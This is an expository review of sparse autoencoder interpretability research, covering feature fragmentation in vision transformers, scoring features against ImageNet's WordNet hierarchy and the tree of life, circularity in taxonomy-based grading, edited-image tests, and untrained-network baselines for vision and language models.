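Many SAEs for vision transformers reconstruct each image patch separately. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues prove that shuffling an image's patches leaves the loss of such an SAE unchanged (*The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, 2026). The loss therefore doesn't favor one dictionary entry that covers a whole dog over several that cover scattered pieces of it.

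Their alternative divides each patch's code into a part $s_i$ that should vary smoothly across the image and a part for local detail. To the usual loss they add a penalty on differences between neighbouring patches $i$ and $j$,

$$\frac{\mu}{2} \sum_{i,j} w_{ij} \lVert s_i - s_j \rVert_2^2$$

where $w_{ij}$ is the strength of the connection between the patches and $\mu$ is the weight of the penalty. A related term encourages contrast in the part for local detail.

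Mencattini and colleagues tested this on DINOv2's activations for ADE20K. For each labelled class, they compared the SAE's best single entry with a linear classifier trained to detect the class. On average, the best entry reached 57.5% of the classifier's score with a TopK SAE and 65.4% with the new version. The new version reconstructed the activations less accurately, mostly in their fine detail. DINOv2 did not change, so the TopK SAE had missed structure already present in DINOv2's activations.

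People usually outline an object as one connected region, so the penalty and the ADE20K annotations favour similar features. Mencattini and colleagues also tested the method on artificial data with known concepts, where it improved recovery in 288 of 300 settings. But they designed these data to contain concepts that extend over neighbouring patches. The method might help less with concepts scattered across an image, such as a repeated small object.

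Fragmentation also affects the comparison between CLIP's accident feature and DINOv2's separate features for patterns such as crumpled metal. The SAE may cause some of that fragmentation, but it is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because Stevens and colleagues used the same kind of SAE for both models.

### Comparing features with ImageNet's hierarchy

After training an SAE, researchers need some way to judge its features, and they often use an existing taxonomy. Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Hierarchical Structure in Vision Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained an SAE on each of DINOv2's 40 layers, using ImageNet photographs. For each entry $k$, they listed the set $C_k$ of ImageNet classes that activated it and found the smallest WordNet group $h_k$ containing all of them. The entry's coverage is

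$$\frac{|C_k|}{|L(h_k)|}$$

where $L(h_k)$ is the set of all ImageNet classes in that group. In layer 24, one entry responded to seven bird species and had a coverage of 0.119, which matches seven of ImageNet's 59 bird classes. In layer 36, 90 entries responded to more than one class and had a coverage of exactly 1. They included entries for whales, sharks and rays, woodwind instruments, and warships.

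These 90 are less than 1% of the 12,288 entries in the dictionary, but coverage can understate how well an entry matches a large group. If an entry responded to all 118 dog classes and to fire engines, the smallest WordNet group containing them all would include most of ImageNet, and the entry's coverage would fall from 1 to less than 0.15. A whale entry only has to respond to orcas and grey whales to reach full coverage. The depth of WordNet's branches and the number of classes ImageNet took from each therefore affect which features look complete.

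WordNet also lacks groups for many visual properties. A feature for things held in a hand might respond to hammers, harmonicas and freshly caught fish. It could be precise and useful to the model but would have very low coverage. Conversely, a feature that groups orcas with grey whales may reflect their similar shapes and the sea around them rather than knowledge that both are whales.

Olson and colleagues conclude that DINOv2 captures hierarchical concepts. Their results support this for the later layers, although they write in their discussion that early layers align better. Comparing the features with a randomly rearranged WordNet tree would show how much of the match to expect by chance. Comparing them with the hierarchy that Santurkar and colleagues rebuilt by visual similarity would be more informative. If DINOv2's features matched that hierarchy better than WordNet's, visual similarity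 would be the simpler explanation.

### Comparing features with the tree of life

The biological classification of species depends less on ImageNet. Pach and colleagues trained a Matryoshka SAE, which has a nested dictionary, on CLIP's activations for iNaturalist photographs. A small first group of entries must reconstruct the activations as well as it can on its own, and so must each larger group, which includes the groups before it. This encourages the first entries to be general and the later ones specific.

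The researchers set the sizes of the five groups to 3, 16, 69, 359 and 1,536, based on the numbers of kingdoms, phyla, classes, orders and families in iNaturalist's taxonomy. For each entry, they took the 16 images that activated it most and calculated the depth of each pair's closest common ancestor in the taxonomy. The average depths, from the first group to the last, were 3.33, 2.92, 3.85, 3.86 and 4.06.

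Pach and colleagues suggest that the SAE's hierarchy can align with the human one, but the match is loose. Later groups are more specific on average, though the second is more general than the first. The first group has three entries because there are three kingdoms, yet its images typically came from the same biological class, two levels below kingdom. The groups' averages span little more than one taxonomic level, although the group sizes were based on five.

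Copying the group sizes gave the SAE no information about which species belong together, so it did not guarantee a match. But the nested design encourages a progression from general to specific regardless of the data. To show that the taxonomy's sizes mattered, the researchers would need to compare them with other sizes.

### When grading by a taxonomy becomes circular

Comparing a model's features with a taxonomy is circular to the extent that the taxonomy helped produce those features. The clearest case would be a network trained on ImageNet's 1,000 labels. If its last layer separated those classes, that would show that training had worked, but not that the classes are natural divisions of the visual world.

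The DINOv2 result is less circular because the model never received the labels. The model could have failed the test, and the entries from layer 24 mostly did. But WordNet supplied the search terms for ImageNet's photographs, those photographs guided the selection of most of DINOv2's training data, and the SAE also learned from ImageNet. If a curator collects many photographs of sharks and few of the fish that resemble them, sharks will form a more distinct group in the data, and a feature for sharks will partly be a result of how the photographs were collected.

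Scoring hierarchies without a reference taxonomy doesn't completely remove the taxonomy's influence. Grandien and colleagues designed measures that don't need a correct hierarchy for comparison. They checked some of these measures by applying them to ImageNet's hierarchy. This is reasonable, since a measure that gave every familiar hierarchy a low score would be hard to trust, but it also makes ImageNet part of the standard for a good hierarchy.

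### Changing one thing in the picture

Klotz and colleagues tested whether common scores can distinguish a trained sparse autoencoder (SAE) from one with random weights. The coherence score introduced by Pach and colleagues was nearly the same for both. This weakens conclusions based on the score's average over a dictionary, although the score was designed for individual features. Another score, which measures how well an SAE preserves similarities between images, was higher for the untrained SAE.

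The match with annotations did fall for the untrained SAE, but not to zero, because a large dictionary will contain some matches by luck. Klotz and colleagues therefore subtract the untrained SAE's score from the trained one's. They also let up to three entries count together as a match, since detecting a striped belly might require combining an entry that responds to stripes with one that responds to bellies.

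A match can still come from something that usually accompanies the attribute. To test for this, the researchers used an image generator to change one thing in a photograph, for example turning a bird's plain belly into a striped one. The entries matched to "striped belly" should switch on, and those matched to "plain belly" should switch off. The score is

$$\Delta_{\text{add}} - \Delta_{\text{rem}}$$

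where each $\Delta$ is the average change in whether the matching entries are active. If the first set switched on in 60% of the pairs and the second switched off in 50%, with no changes the other way, the score would be 0.6 − (−0.5), or 1.1. Untrained SAEs and random activations scored close to zero.

For TopK SAEs trained on birds, the match with annotations grew with dictionary size, but the response to edited images peaked early and then fell sharply. Many of the extra matches in the larger dictionaries probably reflected correlations. The edited-image test gives better evidence of what an entry responds to, but it can only examine attributes that someone annotated. Klotz and colleagues acknowledge that the annotations' quality and detail limit their method, much as Broden limits Network Dissection.

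### Features in untrained vision networks

If a tool finds the same kind of feature in a trained network and in one with random weights, training can't be the reason, because the random network has learned nothing from labels or photographs. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023) compares a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10 with an untrained version.

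The researchers compared single units with directions found by clustering the network's activations. In a test modelled on an experiment with people, they gave a program nine images that strongly activated a unit or direction and had it choose which of two other images also did. The program picked the image more similar to the nine, based on average colour, visual structure, or whether the images had the same CIFAR-10 label. The more often the program was right, the more interpretable the researchers considered the unit or direction.

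Directions were easier to predict than single units in both the trained and the untrained network, so researchers can't take this advantage as evidence of learned concepts. An untrained network still turns similar images into similar activations, and a clustering algorithm can find groups among those activations.

Before training, colour predicted the groups better than labels did, and training reversed this. Training on labels should have that effect, so the change is a useful baseline for claims about learned categories. But the researchers judged similarity using the same ten labels the network was trained on, so the change doesn't show that the network would have found those categories without them.

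Subtracting the untrained network's result removes what comes from the network's design and from simple properties of the test images. It doesn't separate the effects of the training labels and the training photographs, so a dog feature that appears only after training could come from either.

### Features in untrained language models

The problem is more striking in language models. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to about 7 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. A larger language model explained each feature based on text that activated it. The researchers then tested whether the explanation helped that model recognise which words in new text activated the feature.

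In many settings, explanations of features from the random models scored about as well as those from the trained models. When a trained model instead received random noise in place of consistent word representations, the scores fell close to chance. The SAEs therefore needed some structure in the input, but the model did not need to have learned anything from it.

Heap and colleagues suggest that a random network may preserve structure already present in text. If a word always enters the network as the same list of numbers, it will tend to produce similar activations each time, and an SAE can learn an entry for it. That entry is easy to explain, for example as "the word *serendipitous*", but it is little evidence of what the model learned.

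However, features from later layers responded to a wider range of words in trained models than in random ones, where they mostly responded to one or a few. The usual scores did not capture this difference. The gap between trained and random models was also larger for small models, and earlier studies of one-layer language models and of models trained on chess games found clear differences. The result is therefore a reason for caution about particular scores and does not show that SAEs find nothing in trained models.

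It may also apply less directly to vision, because words recur exactly but two photographs of a dog rarely share an identical patch. A random vision network could still preserve colours and textures, as the ResNet experiment suggests, so an SAE might find an entry for brown fur. On ImageNet, many of the images activating that entry would show dogs, and an interpreter who skipped the untrained control could mistake it for a learned dog feature.

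### New words for a model's concepts

Even with better controls and larger vocabularies, interpreters assume that a suitable name exists. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people and machines have different concepts, so understanding AI will require new words. Some of these words would name precise human concepts to teach to machines, and others would name machine concepts that people need to learn. A useful word should be general enough to apply in many contexts but specific enough to convey precise information.

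GoogLeNet has a unit that responds to satellite dishes and sombreros. It might respond consistently to one shape, a wide, shallow disc with a raised centre, rather than combining two unrelated things as the label "mixed unit" suggests. A new word for that shape would avoid forcing the unit into one of ImageNet's classes. Researchers could test the word by teaching it to people from examples and checking whether they can predict how the unit responds to new objects.

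Hewitt and colleagues draw their evidence from language models. They created one new word that controls the length of a model's responses and another that makes its responses more varied. Both examples show that a new word can help people control a model. But people already understood length and variety, so neither example shows people learning a concept that was previously available only to the machine.

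The meaning of a new word would also depend on the images used to teach it. If every example of the disc-shaped concept came from ImageNet, learners might conclude that the word means "hat or dish" and not apply it to a pond seen from above. To test this, two groups could learn the word from different probe datasets and then predict the unit's response to the same new photographs. If their predictions differed, the word's meaning would depend on the probe dataset, as it does with the labels "pool table" and "horse".
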